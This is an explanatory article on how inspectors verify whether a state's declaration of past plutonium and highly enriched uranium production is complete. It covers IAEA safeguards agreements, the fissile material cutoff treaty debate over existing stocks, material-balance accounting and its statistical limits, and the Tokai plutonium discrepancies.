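# Verifying the completeness of a state's declaration of past nuclear material production

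## What a declaration of past production contains and when it is complete

A nuclear weapon needs a core of highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium, both of which have to be manufactured. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, most states have promised not to build such weapons. A state that joins the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors then check the declaration. They can weigh and analyse the material the state presents, but it is much harder to decide whether the state left something out. If the state ran enrichment plants or reactors for years before inspections began, the answer depends on how much material those facilities produced.

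### Two routes to bomb material

According to the IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary, natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. A uranium bomb needs the rarer isotope, uranium-235, and enrichment raises its share. Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 is low enriched (LEU), and uranium with 20 percent or more is highly enriched (HEU). Enrichment techniques, including fast-spinning gas centrifuges and large electromagnets, separate the incoming uranium into an enriched product and a depleted remainder, the tails, without creating any uranium-235. The amount of uranium-235 in the feed must therefore equal the total in the product and tails, apart from any that sticks inside the equipment.

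A little arithmetic shows why inspectors care about the tails. Let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and tails, and let f, p and w be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Then:

F = P + W

fF = pP + wW

P = F × (f − w) / (p − w)

Suppose a plant takes in 6.2 tonnes of natural uranium and produces 90 percent enriched HEU. It has made about 28 kg of HEU if the tails still hold 0.3 percent uranium-235, and nearly 35 kg if they hold 0.2 percent. An inspector who knew the feed exactly but misjudged the tails by a tenth of a percentage point would be wrong about the product by a quarter.

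Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so producers make it in reactors. A uranium-238 nucleus in the fuel absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive fission products, until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. This process leaves behind fission-product waste and leftover uranium, and it also changes the reactor itself. Kretzschmar's *Digging in the past to pave the way for the future*, an introduction to reconstructing past production, gives the example of the graphite in some reactors. The graphite stays in place for the reactor's whole life while neutrons slowly change its isotopic make-up, so a sample can show how much plutonium the reactor produced.

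Both routes yield far more residue than product. To hide some of the product, a state must also hide or explain the matching residue.

### The initial report

The terms of inspection come from a model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 62, the state sends the IAEA an initial report on all nuclear material subject to safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring the agency uses to check that nobody diverts such material to weapons. The report covers the material as of the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and it is due within 30 days of that day. The agency uses the report to build a single inventory of the state's material, whatever its origin.

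The initial report therefore covers only the stocks a state holds at one point in time. Paragraph 62 does not require a history of production, and paragraph 53 requires a state to keep its records for only five years, while a weapons programme may have run for decades. Inspectors who want the history depend heavily on what the state has kept and is willing to show.

Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT must file an initial report, though some with very little material are exempt under an older form of protocol, which the IAEA Board of Governors recognised as a weakness in 2005. The five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) accept safeguards voluntarily, on civilian facilities that they offer. India, Israel and Pakistan accept them only on specified items, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across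 190 states in 2024* shows that this arrangement is still in operation. The states with the most production to account for therefore have no obligation to file an initial report covering it, and anything they publish about it is voluntary.

If a state does file its report, paragraph 71 gives the agency the right to verify it through ad hoc inspections. In the routine inspections that follow under paragraph 72, inspectors compare the state's reports with its records, verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of the material, and look into the causes of any material unaccounted for. Material unaccounted for is the difference between the stock shown in the books and the measured stock.

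The weak point is inspectors' access. During the first check, they may go wherever the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is nuclear material. During routine inspections, they may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance. In both cases, the state's own declaration largely determines where inspectors look. For wider access, the agency must request a special inspection under paragraphs 73 and 77, consult the state and, if it objects, take the dispute to the Board. Drawing on his years as an inspector, Kelley (2023) argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency has in effect lost this right by not using it for half a century. He counts two minor exceptions, Romania in 1992, which had asked for the inspection, and North Korea in 1993, which refused it.

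### How much is enough to matter

Inspectors measure a possible gap against the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for HEU, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for LEU, which needs further enrichment before use in a bomb. These figures allow for processing losses, so they are not critical masses (the smallest amounts that will sustain a chain reaction). The HEU figure counts only uranium-235, so it corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, but 125 kg at 20 percent.

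The material's form matters as well as its weight because it affects how quickly a state could make weapon components. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium or HEU metal into finished components in seven to ten days. The work would take one to three months if the plutonium were still in used fuel, and three to twelve months if the state started from LEU.

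These amounts are small compared with the output of a large programme. If a state has made a tonne of plutonium, a one percent error in the estimate is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything the state declared exists as declared, and complete if the state left out nothing it should have declared. An inspector can establish correctness by counting, weighing and sampling. Measuring the declared stock cannot establish completeness, because completeness means that nothing else exists that the state should have declared.

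The two words appeared together as early as 1972, in paragraph 58 of the model agreement, but there they concern a plant operator's stocktaking, and they were applied to a whole country only later. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a transcript from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, records former IAEA staff discussing the inspections of the 1990s. One of them, Laura, recalls the group working out the expression in the office of Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General. They argued at length over whether correctness already implied completeness, and decided that it did not. Correctness meant that a state had what it said it had. Completeness meant that inspectors had verified that nobody had diverted the declared material and that there was no undeclared material or activity. This meaning of completeness is slightly broader than the usual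 definition today, which leaves out diversion.

Another speaker, Demetrius, remembers that the staff concluded after Iraq and North Korea that correctness was no longer good enough, and then applied that lesson to South Africa. Events may not have happened in quite that order. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, asked Blix in 1991 to "verify the completeness" of the inventory of South Africa, whose initial report did not mention its dismantled weapons programme. North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992, after that request. Iraq came first and did the most to change minds.

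### What Iraq showed

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors visited its declared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers there, and the agency found a large secret weapons programme. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes the work at Al Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. The site had three declared facilities (two research reactors and a fuel laboratory). In other buildings there, which no inspector had visited, Iraqi staff had separated plutonium from secretly irradiated uranium, converted uranium into the compounds needed for enrichment, and run electromagnetic enrichment equipment. Iraq had larger plants elsewhere.

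Iraq properly declared the uranium ore concentrate it imported from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse it. But it also produced more than 100 tonnes of its own concentrate at Al Qaim and fed that to an undeclared conversion plant. Weighing material at the declared facilities, however carefully, would not have revealed the enrichment magnets in another building.

Some of this plainly breached the agreement, but some of it was legal, which is more troubling for the safeguards system. Safeguards under INFCIRC/153 begin only once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so Iraq did not have to report the concentrate from Al Qaim. It also had no firm duty to tell the agency about a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material went in, by which time the plant could be almost finished.

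Rosenthal and colleagues blame the text of the model agreement only in part. Its first two paragraphs gave the agency the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. But the detailed procedures favored checking declared material, and over two decades the agency had settled into doing that. They suggest there was also a tacit assumption that if a state cheated, another government's intelligence service would notice and tell the agency where to look. At least one government did suspect the enrichment site at Al Tarmiya before the war, but even if it had told the agency, the agency might have had no plausible way to follow up.

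### What the Additional Protocol added

The main fix was the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. It supplements the safeguards agreement, and each state decides whether to accept it. A state that accepts it reports on uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, the manufacture of certain equipment such as centrifuge parts, and exports of specified items, in addition to nuclear material. Inspectors gain "complementary access", which lets them go anywhere on the site of a declared facility, including buildings like the others at Tuwaitha, and to facilities that the state says it has decommissioned. They can also ask to visit other locations to resolve a question about the correctness or completeness of the state's reports. The usual notice is 24 hours, or two hours or less for a building on a site where inspectors are already working.

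A few of the less prominent provisions are important for verifying past production. Inspectors can take environmental samples, typically swipes of dust whose particles show what kind of material people once handled in a room. At some locations they can examine old production and shipping records. The state must also report where it keeps or further processes certain wastes that contain plutonium or HEU and are no longer under safeguards.

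Negotiators chose to limit the protocol. The IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify everything a state reports under it, and proposals to cover dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, were dropped before the final talks began. Where a state has both agreements in force and the agency finds no sign of anything undeclared, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities, as it first did in 1999. Even then, the agency offers credible assurance and says that absolute assurance is not possible.

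### Working out what should exist

Wider access helps only if inspectors have some idea where to go, because the material is too compact to find by searching a whole country. A significant quantity of 90 percent HEU, 28 kg as uranium metal, takes up about a litre and a half, and 8 kg of plutonium takes up less than half a litre.

To check a declaration, inspectors can ask what should be there instead of what is there, as Kretzschmar puts it. They reconstruct how much HEU or plutonium the state's plants made over their lifetimes, add any imports, and subtract what the state used up, exported or lost to waste. They then compare the result with the stock the state shows them. If the state shows less, either the estimate is off or there is material somewhere else. Residues from each production route make the estimate possible when the state's own account is not enough.

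This reasoning covers only the plants that inspectors know about. A perfect balance at every declared facility in Iraq would have revealed nothing about a separate enrichment line running on separate uranium. Tracking uranium supply gives a partial check, because a hidden plant needs feed from a mine or a seller. This is one reason the protocol's reporting on mines matters. But successfully reconstructing the output of known plants is weak evidence about whether unknown ones exist.

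Verification proceeds roughly as follows. The parties settle which material the declaration has to cover. Inspectors draw up a material balance for each plant, audit the operating records behind it, and test both against physical evidence from equipment, reactors and waste. If a state refuses access, analysts estimate production from outside. Someone also has to look for material that was never recorded. Throughout, people have to preserve the records, plants and waste until someone has studied them. Kelley places this first among his six lessons from South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

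## Whether a declaration must cover stocks made before a treaty

States that already have nuclear weapons have no duty to file an initial report. For more than thirty years, diplomats have discussed a fissile material cutoff treaty, which would place some limits on these states by banning the production of plutonium and HEU for weapons, but they still have no agreed text. One of the main obstacles is disagreement over whether the treaty should also cover existing plutonium and HEU.

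### The Shannon mandate

The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, is responsible for the talks. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 1994 it asked Gerald Shannon, a Canadian ambassador, to find terms for starting negotiations. Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt insisted on a mandate that explicitly included stockpiles, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995). The five nuclear-weapon states and India pointed out that the United Nations resolution behind the talks, which had passed by consensus, mentioned only production. Earlier resolutions had included stocks, and had passed by large majorities but never by consensus.

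Shannon got agreement by leaving open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) set out a mandate for a committee to negotiate an "effectively verifiable treaty banning the production of fissile material" for weapons. Taken alone, that wording favors the nuclear-weapon states. But the report also recorded the delegations' agreement that any of them could raise past production, or the management of existing material, once the committee met. A government that cites the mandate as a reason to exclude stocks is therefore ignoring that agreement.

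Even the name of the proposed fissile material cut-off treaty is contested. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR 2023) points out that "cut-off" suggests a halt to future production, which raises the question of what happens to material already produced. Some writers use the abbreviation FM(C)T, with the C in brackets, to avoid taking sides.

The 1995 committee never started work, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty*. In August 1998 the Conference again decided to set up a committee with the same mandate, and in 2009 it adopted a programme of work centred on the same negotiations. Neither decision led to a treaty.

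### The case for covering old stocks

In a 2025 explanation of its vote at the United Nations, Pakistan called a treaty that only stops future production a "non-starter", saying it would perpetuate asymmetries and contribute nothing to disarmament. Pakistan said the main advocates of such a treaty are the few states for which it would be "cost-free".

Estimates of existing stocks give this argument some support. *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks* (Podvig, Diakov and colleagues, 2017), a volume of papers from UNIDIR, reproduces estimates for the end of 2014. Russia had about 679 tonnes of HEU and the United States 599, out of 1,370 tonnes worldwide. Pakistan had about 3 tonnes. India, the rival Pakistan worries about most, had a similar amount of HEU but 5.7 tonnes of plutonium outside civilian use, compared with Pakistan's 0.19. By another estimate in the volume, the world's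 military material would be enough for more than 150,000 weapons. A state with a very large stock could stop producing material and still enlarge its arsenal for decades.

Like Pakistan, South Africa doubted in 2014 that a simple cutoff would serve disarmament, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Japan assumes the CD presidency*. Supporters of wider scope also argue that a treaty that excludes existing stocks gives non-nuclear-weapon states little reason to join, since they have already given up producing material for weapons.

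Pakistan also has an interest here, because without a treaty it can keep producing nuclear material. This is a reason to doubt how much Pakistan wants a deal, but it does not reduce the asymmetry.

### The case for future production only

Opponents of covering existing stocks base their legal argument on the consensus resolution, but their practical argument is stronger. If the treaty covered stocks, it could lose the support of the states whose production it is meant to stop, and inspectors might never be able to verify those stocks anyway.

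Past stocks are hard to verify partly because they are so large. Diakov, a Russian physicist who has studied his country's plutonium production, calculates that a one percent discrepancy in HEU accounts would come to about 8 tonnes for the United States and 12 for Russia, enough for 400 to 600 weapons. Discrepancies on that scale can arise without deception, as the published American and British accounts show. Operators kept poor records in the early years and have since rebuilt or demolished many of the plants. Production leaves traces in the equipment, but material used in weapons tests or submarine reactors mostly leaves nothing an inspector can examine. A state could therefore overstate those uses and keep the difference.

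The United States went further in 2004 and objected to verification of the treaty in general. It argued that the inspections needed "could compromise key signatories' core national security interests" and would cost so much that many countries would hesitate to accept them. The Acronym Institute believes this amounted to rejecting the Shannon mandate, which calls for an effectively verifiable treaty. In May 2006 the United States submitted its own draft text.

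These objections are strong against a treaty that would require verifying old stocks to the kilogram, but much weaker against asking a state to declare a total. Leaving the stocks out also creates a verification problem.

### Telling new material from old

Suppose a production-only treaty takes effect in 2030, and in 2040 inspectors find 20 kg of plutonium at a military site. Possessing it breaks no rule. The state says it made the plutonium in 1985, and inspectors can't check that claim against a declaration because the state never declared its old stock.

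Besides using such finds, inspectors could monitor the known enrichment and reprocessing plants to establish that no new material left them for weapons. They could do this without knowing the size of old stocks. A secret plant would be a harder case, because its product could be hidden in an undeclared military stock.

The obvious answer is to date the material by its radioactive decay. Separated plutonium can be dated by the americium that builds up as one plutonium isotope decays, and HEU by the thorium-230 that forms very slowly from uranium-234. Weapon-grade HEU contains roughly 1 percent uranium-234, which has a half-life of about 245,000 years, so 28 kg of this HEU would accumulate only about 8 milligrams of thorium-230 in ten years, though a good laboratory can measure that amount.

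But the clock shows when someone last purified the material, not when a plant first made it. A state may have ordinary reasons to clean up ageing plutonium, and plutonium made in 1985 but purified in 2035 looks as if it were made in 2035. A recent date therefore needs an explanation but does not prove a violation. New material can also seem older than it is if incomplete purification left decay products in it, and blending new material with old gives a misleading date in between. Comparing several decay clocks can expose crude attempts to disguise the date in these ways, though perhaps not careful ones. Even without such attempts, it would be hard to tell whether material made within a year or two of the cutoff was made before or after it.

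The larger limitation is access, because dating requires a sample and no nuclear-armed state is likely to let inspectors take one from a warhead. Dating the plutonium in one room also can't show how much is in another.

A declared total helps when dating cannot show whether material was produced before or after the treaty began. If a state declared 5 tonnes at the start and inspectors later find 5.5, the extra half tonne is either new or was concealed, and the state is in breach either way. But this requires someone to be able to measure the 5 tonnes, which the nuclear-armed states resist.

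A state could also add to its weapons material without a secret plant by transferring civilian plutonium it already has, which would not count as production. At the end of 2014 the world had about 272 tonnes of separated civilian plutonium, including 104 tonnes in Britain. Some members of a United Nations expert group on the treaty therefore argued that it should prevent any increase in the material assigned to weapons, and that this requires baseline declarations.

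### What a partial deal could cover

The most sensitive part of a state's stock is the material in weapons, because even the average amount per warhead is secret. Naval fuel comes next. The United States has set aside 128 tonnes of HEU for its ships and submarines, and if Russia has reserved a similar amount, the two reserves together are enough for over 10,000 weapons. Navies keep their fuel designs secret, but Diakov sees no reason why they could not declare a total.

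Even excess material, which a state has declared it no longer needs for weapons, can be hard to verify, because some of it is still in the shape of weapon components and stays classified until someone melts it down or blends it. Under the Trilateral Initiative, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked out ways to inspect such material. These methods were designed to hide the quantities from the inspectors, so they cannot simply be reused to check a declared quantity.

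Civilian material is the least difficult case. Nine states, including all five nuclear-weapon states, agreed in 1998 to report their civilian plutonium each year. Their reports do not all cover the same material, because Russia and China include only plutonium separated from the fuel of civilian power reactors.

One compromise would start with the easy categories, monitoring only civilian or excess stocks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials* suggests something similar for states new to arms control, for example starting with plutonium from dismantled warheads. This approach would usefully stop that material from returning to weapons, but it would hardly satisfy Pakistan, because it leaves out the stocks that make the arsenals unequal.

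States could also declare all their stocks without any verification. In the simplest version, each state would publish three numbers, for warheads, HEU and separated plutonium. Podvig, a researcher at UNIDIR and Princeton University, thinks this would be more useful than it looks. Independent analysts can estimate most national stocks from public data, and governments know more than those analysts do, so someone might notice a badly false total. A smaller lie would probably go unnoticed, because the outside estimates are rough. The 2014 estimate of world HEU, for example, had a margin of error of plus or minus 125 tonnes.

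### Podvig's deferred verification

Podvig's proposal is meant to produce a binding figure for the weapons stockpile without inspecting it, at least at first.

The state begins by dividing its nuclear complex in two. The closed segment holds the warheads, whether deployed or in reserve, along with other material in the active military inventory and the facilities that handle it. Everything else goes into the open segment: civilian material, naval fuel activities, waste, and every plant that makes or ever made plutonium or HEU. (Some naval HEU might still be off limits in practice, as participants noted when UNIDIR discussed the idea in Geneva in 2016.)

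The state then declares a figure for each segment. The figure for the closed segment has to be exact, which should be possible because states keep close track of material in weapons. If that figure might reveal how much material a warhead contains, the state can move extra material into the segment before making the declaration. The state may correct the figure for the open segment later, because it includes waste and residues that nobody has measured well.

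From then on, nothing may enter the closed segment, and inspectors must measure whatever leaves. If the state declared 50 tonnes of HEU and 20 tonnes have come out after some years of dismantling warheads, 30 should remain. The check on the total is deferred until the state empties the segment or opens it for a full inventory, when the amounts must add up to 50 tonnes. Meanwhile, inspectors work through the open segment, studying production history and visiting old plants, to gain confidence that no material lies outside both segments.

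At the Geneva meeting, participants worried that a state might misstate the closed figure. Others replied that doing so would bring no military or political advantage, and that the final emptying would make it impossible to keep any material back. This reply is only partly convincing. If the state had 48 tonnes and declared 50, it could later add 2 tonnes from a secret plant, and the final total would match the declaration. If it had 52 and declared 50, it would need to remove 2 tonnes undetected. The scheme therefore depends on controlling what crosses the boundary, and warheads travel between bases, submarines and workshops. Podvig says that states would have to design such controls, but he does not propose any himself.

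The other weakness is that a definitive check is possible only once the weapons material is gone or open to inspection, which may take decades or never happen. Until then, other states have only a promise that includes a specific figure. Still, the state will find that figure awkward to change, and giving it reveals none of the secrets that the nuclear-armed governments say they are protecting.

### Diakov's phased declarations

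Diakov starts from what a full declaration would need to contain, which is the state's production history as well as its current holdings:

Z = P − (T + W + NW)

Z is the current stock, P is everything the state ever produced, T is what it used in tests, W is what ended up in waste, and NW is what went to non-weapon purposes such as naval fuel. The state would also give the errors in its estimates and support the figures with records.

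He does not expect any nuclear-armed state to provide all this at once. In the first phase, each would declare only its total inventory of weapons-usable material. Later declarations would correct that figure and add detail about production, use and categories. Verification would follow a separate schedule, starting with the less sensitive material and extending to the rest through further agreements, each with a negotiated timetable.

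Diakov admits that the first phase would do little for verification. He also insists that the total must include the material in weapons, since a declaration without it would omit the most important material. The nuclear-armed states may well refuse this demand at the outset.

Podvig agrees that a gradual approach is probably the only one such states would accept, but he sees a legal difficulty with leaving reporting and inspection rules to later agreements. A binding treaty that covers stocks would presumably need definite rules on the day it takes effect. His closed segment provides at least one such rule from the first day, the ban on adding material. Diakov's plan requires less at the start and could stall after any phase.

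Diakov sees grounds to believe that inspectors will never fully verify that a declaration is complete, and leaves it to politicians to decide how much confidence is enough. Podvig expects political support to be harder to find than technical methods, and accepts that the treaty may leave out existing stocks altogether.

### The talks in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Conference re-established five subsidiary bodies to discuss its agenda. The one on nuclear disarmament met informally on six days and discussed "areas of possible convergence" in its possible future work (Conference on Disarmament, 2025), but it did not negotiate a treaty. That autumn Pakistan voted against a paragraph of a General Assembly resolution that asked the Conference to bear the 2009 programme in mind. It also declared that the Shannon mandate, the compromise that had kept stocks under discussion, had "outlived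 its utility", although it had pressed harder than any other state in 1995 to keep them under discussion.

The Conference on Disarmament's *Agenda for the 2026 session* (2026) repeated the previous year's items. Britain, Japan, Canada, the European Union and others urged a production ban in a working paper for the 2026 NPT review conference. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) recounts that the meeting ended in May in deadlock over Iran. In August Pakistan took over the presidency of the Conference on Disarmament for the last part of the session. APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026) reports that Pakistan's representative, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, told members to blame the "long impasse" on their own disagreement, not on the Conference's machinery.

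## Comparing what was made with what is on hand: bulk and item accounting

The basic check on any declaration is to subtract the stock on hand from the stock expected from the records. How well this works depends on the material's form. Liquids, powders and gases require bulk accounting, which involves weighing and analysing the material, always with some error. Fuel assemblies and sealed cans allow item accounting, which involves counting the objects and checking them against a list.

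### The balance equation

Operators divide a plant into material balance areas. In each area, staff measure whatever crosses the boundary and, from time to time, everything inside. For the period between two of these stocktakings, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts here include every increase, such as plutonium that forms in a reactor, and shipments include every decrease, such as waste and radioactive decay. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg and sends out 7,900 kg. According to the books, the closing stock should be 600 kg. If staff measure 570 kg, the MUF is 30 kg. A negative MUF would mean that the measured stock was larger than the book figure.

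The same equation can cover a state's whole production history, with an opening stock of zero. Inspectors in South Africa drew up such a balance for uranium-235.

If 30 kg of plutonium is unaccounted for, someone may have taken it, but the discrepancy could also come from a bookkeeping mistake or ordinary measurement error. At a bulk plant, the IAEA expects the material unaccounted for (MUF) to differ from zero even when nothing is wrong.

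### Where the errors enter

When used fuel arrives at a reprocessing plant, the only figure for its plutonium content is one the power station has calculated from the fuel's time in the reactor. The plant chops up the fuel, dissolves it in acid and pipes the solution into an input tank, where staff make the first accurate measurement. They work out the volume from the pressure of the liquid and send a sample to a laboratory to measure the plutonium concentration. Multiplying volume by concentration gives the amount of plutonium, so an error in either affects the result.

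*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) gives examples of how such errors arise. During testing at Japan's Rokkasho plant, air bubbles collected under sheaths around the measuring tubes in the input tank and distorted the pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost. At a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, the operator filtered samples before analysing them, which removed undissolved bits of fuel and any plutonium they contained.

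Some plutonium never reaches the input tank. It sticks to the hulls, the pieces of metal cladding left after the fuel dissolves, or goes into the waste with solids caught in a filter. More stays in pipes, pumps and evaporators later in the process. Staff often have to estimate this material, called hold-up, because they cannot drain or open the equipment at every stocktaking.

Hold-up was unusually high at a plant in Tokai, Japan, that made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that operators noticed the problem soon after the plant started up in 1988 and that the MUF reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. According to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), the missing material had settled as dust in 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers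 handle plutonium.

The operator had a detector for measuring the dust in place, but its overall uncertainty was about 15 percent, or roughly 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was stuck in the equipment, its measurements could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the glove boxes, and the operator resisted until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million cleaning out old glove boxes and installing new ones. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

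The IAEA publishes the error it expects, as a share of the material involved, when an operator closes a material balance. The figure is 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 percent for making plutonium fuel and 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, but 25 percent for a separate waste store. These values date from the 1970s, and the agency considers them achievable under normal conditions.

### How large a loss inspectors can detect

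The standard deviation of MUF, written σ, summarises the combined effect of these errors. If the errors in the four terms are independent, their squares add:

σ² = σ²(opening stock) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing stock)

If nothing is missing, the MUF should fall within two standard deviations of zero about 95 percent of the time.

A reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an overall error of 1 percent has a σ of about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Rokkasho, for example, could separate about 8 tonnes a year, according to *Study on Japan's Nuclear Materials*.

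Inspectors have to decide how large a MUF should set off an alarm. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), most of them IAEA staff, works through the usual choice. If inspectors will tolerate false alarms in 5 percent of periods, the threshold is 1.65σ, which is 132 kg at this plant. A loss of exactly 132 kg would still escape notice half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the MUF as to raise it. For a 95 percent chance of an alarm, the loss has to be 3.3σ, which is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

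If someone took 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5 percent to about 6 percent. To detect that loss with 95 percent probability, the plant would need a σ of 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of its throughput. Bonner and colleagues accept that large plants cannot achieve this. Lyman cites Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who calculated in 1990 that the detectable loss at Rokkasho would be 246 kg.

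More frequent stocktaking helps detect sudden losses. The plant handles about 667 kg in a month, so σ falls to about 7 kg and the detectable loss to 22 kg, ignoring errors in measuring the stock inside the plant. Frequent stocktaking helps less against slow removal. A study that Bonner and colleagues cite found that annual balances detect losses better than monthly ones when a diverter spreads the removals over the year in the way least likely to attract attention, contrary to what some specialists believed in the 1980s.

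Even a large loss can take months to notice. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe feeding an input tank leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Lyman reports that the loss went unnoticed for eight months, until an anomaly in the accounts provided the first sign of it in March 2005. The operator had previously described the plant's accounting system as the most advanced in the world.

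### Why some errors cancel and others accumulate

Accounting for past production usually means adding together decades of balances, and how the errors combine depends on their type. Random error varies from one measurement to the next, making some readings too high and others too low. Systematic error stays the same over a series of measurements, as when a scale always reads 1 percent heavy.

Suppose the plant runs for 30 years and handles 240 tonnes of plutonium. If all its error is random, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of time:

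80 kg × √30 ≈ 438 kg

That is more than in any single year, but as a share of the plutonium handled it has shrunk from 1 percent to less than 0.2 percent. If all the error is systematic, it grows in step with time:

80 kg × 30 = 2,400 kg

This is still 1 percent of the total.

Real plants have both random and systematic errors. If the yearly σ of 80 kg combines a random part of 64 kg with a systematic part of 48 kg (64² + 48² = 80²), then after 30 years the random part grows to about 350 kg and the systematic part to 1,440 kg, for a combined σ of about 1,480 kg. The systematic part then accounts for nearly all the uncertainty, even though it was the smaller part in the first year.

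A stocktaking error cancels out when the MUFs of successive years are added. One year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so if staff overstate it by 10 kg, the first MUF is 10 kg too low and the second 10 kg too high. Bonner and colleagues model this for a small plant that takes in 4 kg a month and holds 40 kg. The MUFs of neighbouring months have a correlation of −0.48, so a high one tends to come before or after a low one. If the plant holds only 4 kg, systematic errors in receipts and shipments matter more, and the correlation becomes positive. The errors in neighbouring months then tend to be in the same direction, and adding the MUFs does not remove them.

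Staff can reduce a systematic error by measuring a reference sample of known content and correcting the instrument, though some error always remains. Inspectors who arrive after a weapons programme has ended may find the instruments gone and have to rely on calibration records, if the operator kept them.

### Why a MUF of zero does not prove completeness

Although large MUFs can be innocent, a small or zero MUF does not prove that no material was removed. If someone removes 80 kg in a year when measurement errors make the closing stock look 80 kg too large, the two cancel out and the MUF is zero.

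The operator can also manipulate the figure for material unaccounted for (MUF). The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries that can bring the figure to any desired value, such as discarded waste or radioactive decay. An operator who sends 4 kg of plutonium to waste and records 12 kg can remove 8 kg without changing the MUF. Waste suits this purpose because it is hard to measure. The operator can instead remove material from storage cans without changing their recorded contents. Inspectors can catch this by measuring some of the cans themselves and recalculating the balance with their own figures.

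The bigger problem for completeness, though, is material that was never recorded, as happened in Iraq. Even at a declared plant, staff could secretly process an extra batch of fuel and ship the plutonium elsewhere. The batch would appear in neither the receipts nor the shipments, so the equation would still balance. Inspectors need evidence from outside the accounts, such as the plant's power use or the amount of waste in its tanks.

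### The 206 kilograms at Tokai

The reprocessing plant at Tokai shows how hard it is to settle a long-running discrepancy even when the operator cooperates. The plant opened in 1977 and could process about 100 tonnes of fuel a year, an eighth of Rokkasho's capacity. By early 2003 it had processed 1,003 tonnes and extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

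That January the government disclosed a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg, or about 25 significant quantities. It was strictly a shipper/receiver difference, not a MUF. Power stations had calculated how much plutonium was in the fuel they sent, and the plant had measured 206 kg less in its input tank. But it raises the same question as a MUF when reconstructing production, because plutonium that the reactors apparently made had not been found.

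By April a joint working group of the government, the operator and the IAEA had explained 147 kg of it. Japan's science ministry (2003), in *Improvements in Material Accounting at the Tokai Reprocessing Facility*, a report in Japanese, gives three corrections:

- 12 kg had stuck to the hulls and similar scrap. The operator measured it with a neutron detector developed jointly with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.
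- 29 kg had decayed between leaving the power stations and reaching the input tank. The accounts had ignored this loss before 1994.
- 106 kg had bypassed the input tank. Staff washed undissolved solids out of a filter, and some of the washings went straight to the tanks for high-level liquid waste.

This left 59 kg unaccounted for, about 0.9 percent of all the plutonium processed. The ministry called that amount reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation, and the IAEA confirmed the revised figures. The Japan Times reported that the ministry blamed a computational error for the original figure of 206 kg, but just over half of that was real plutonium that had taken a different route through the plant.

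The correction for the waste is the most important and the hardest to check. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the corrections so precisely, because plutonium in hulls and high-level waste is difficult to measure. His doubt is reasonable. If the IAEA's 25 percent figure for waste stores applied here, the 106 kg would be uncertain by about 26 kg, or more than three significant quantities.

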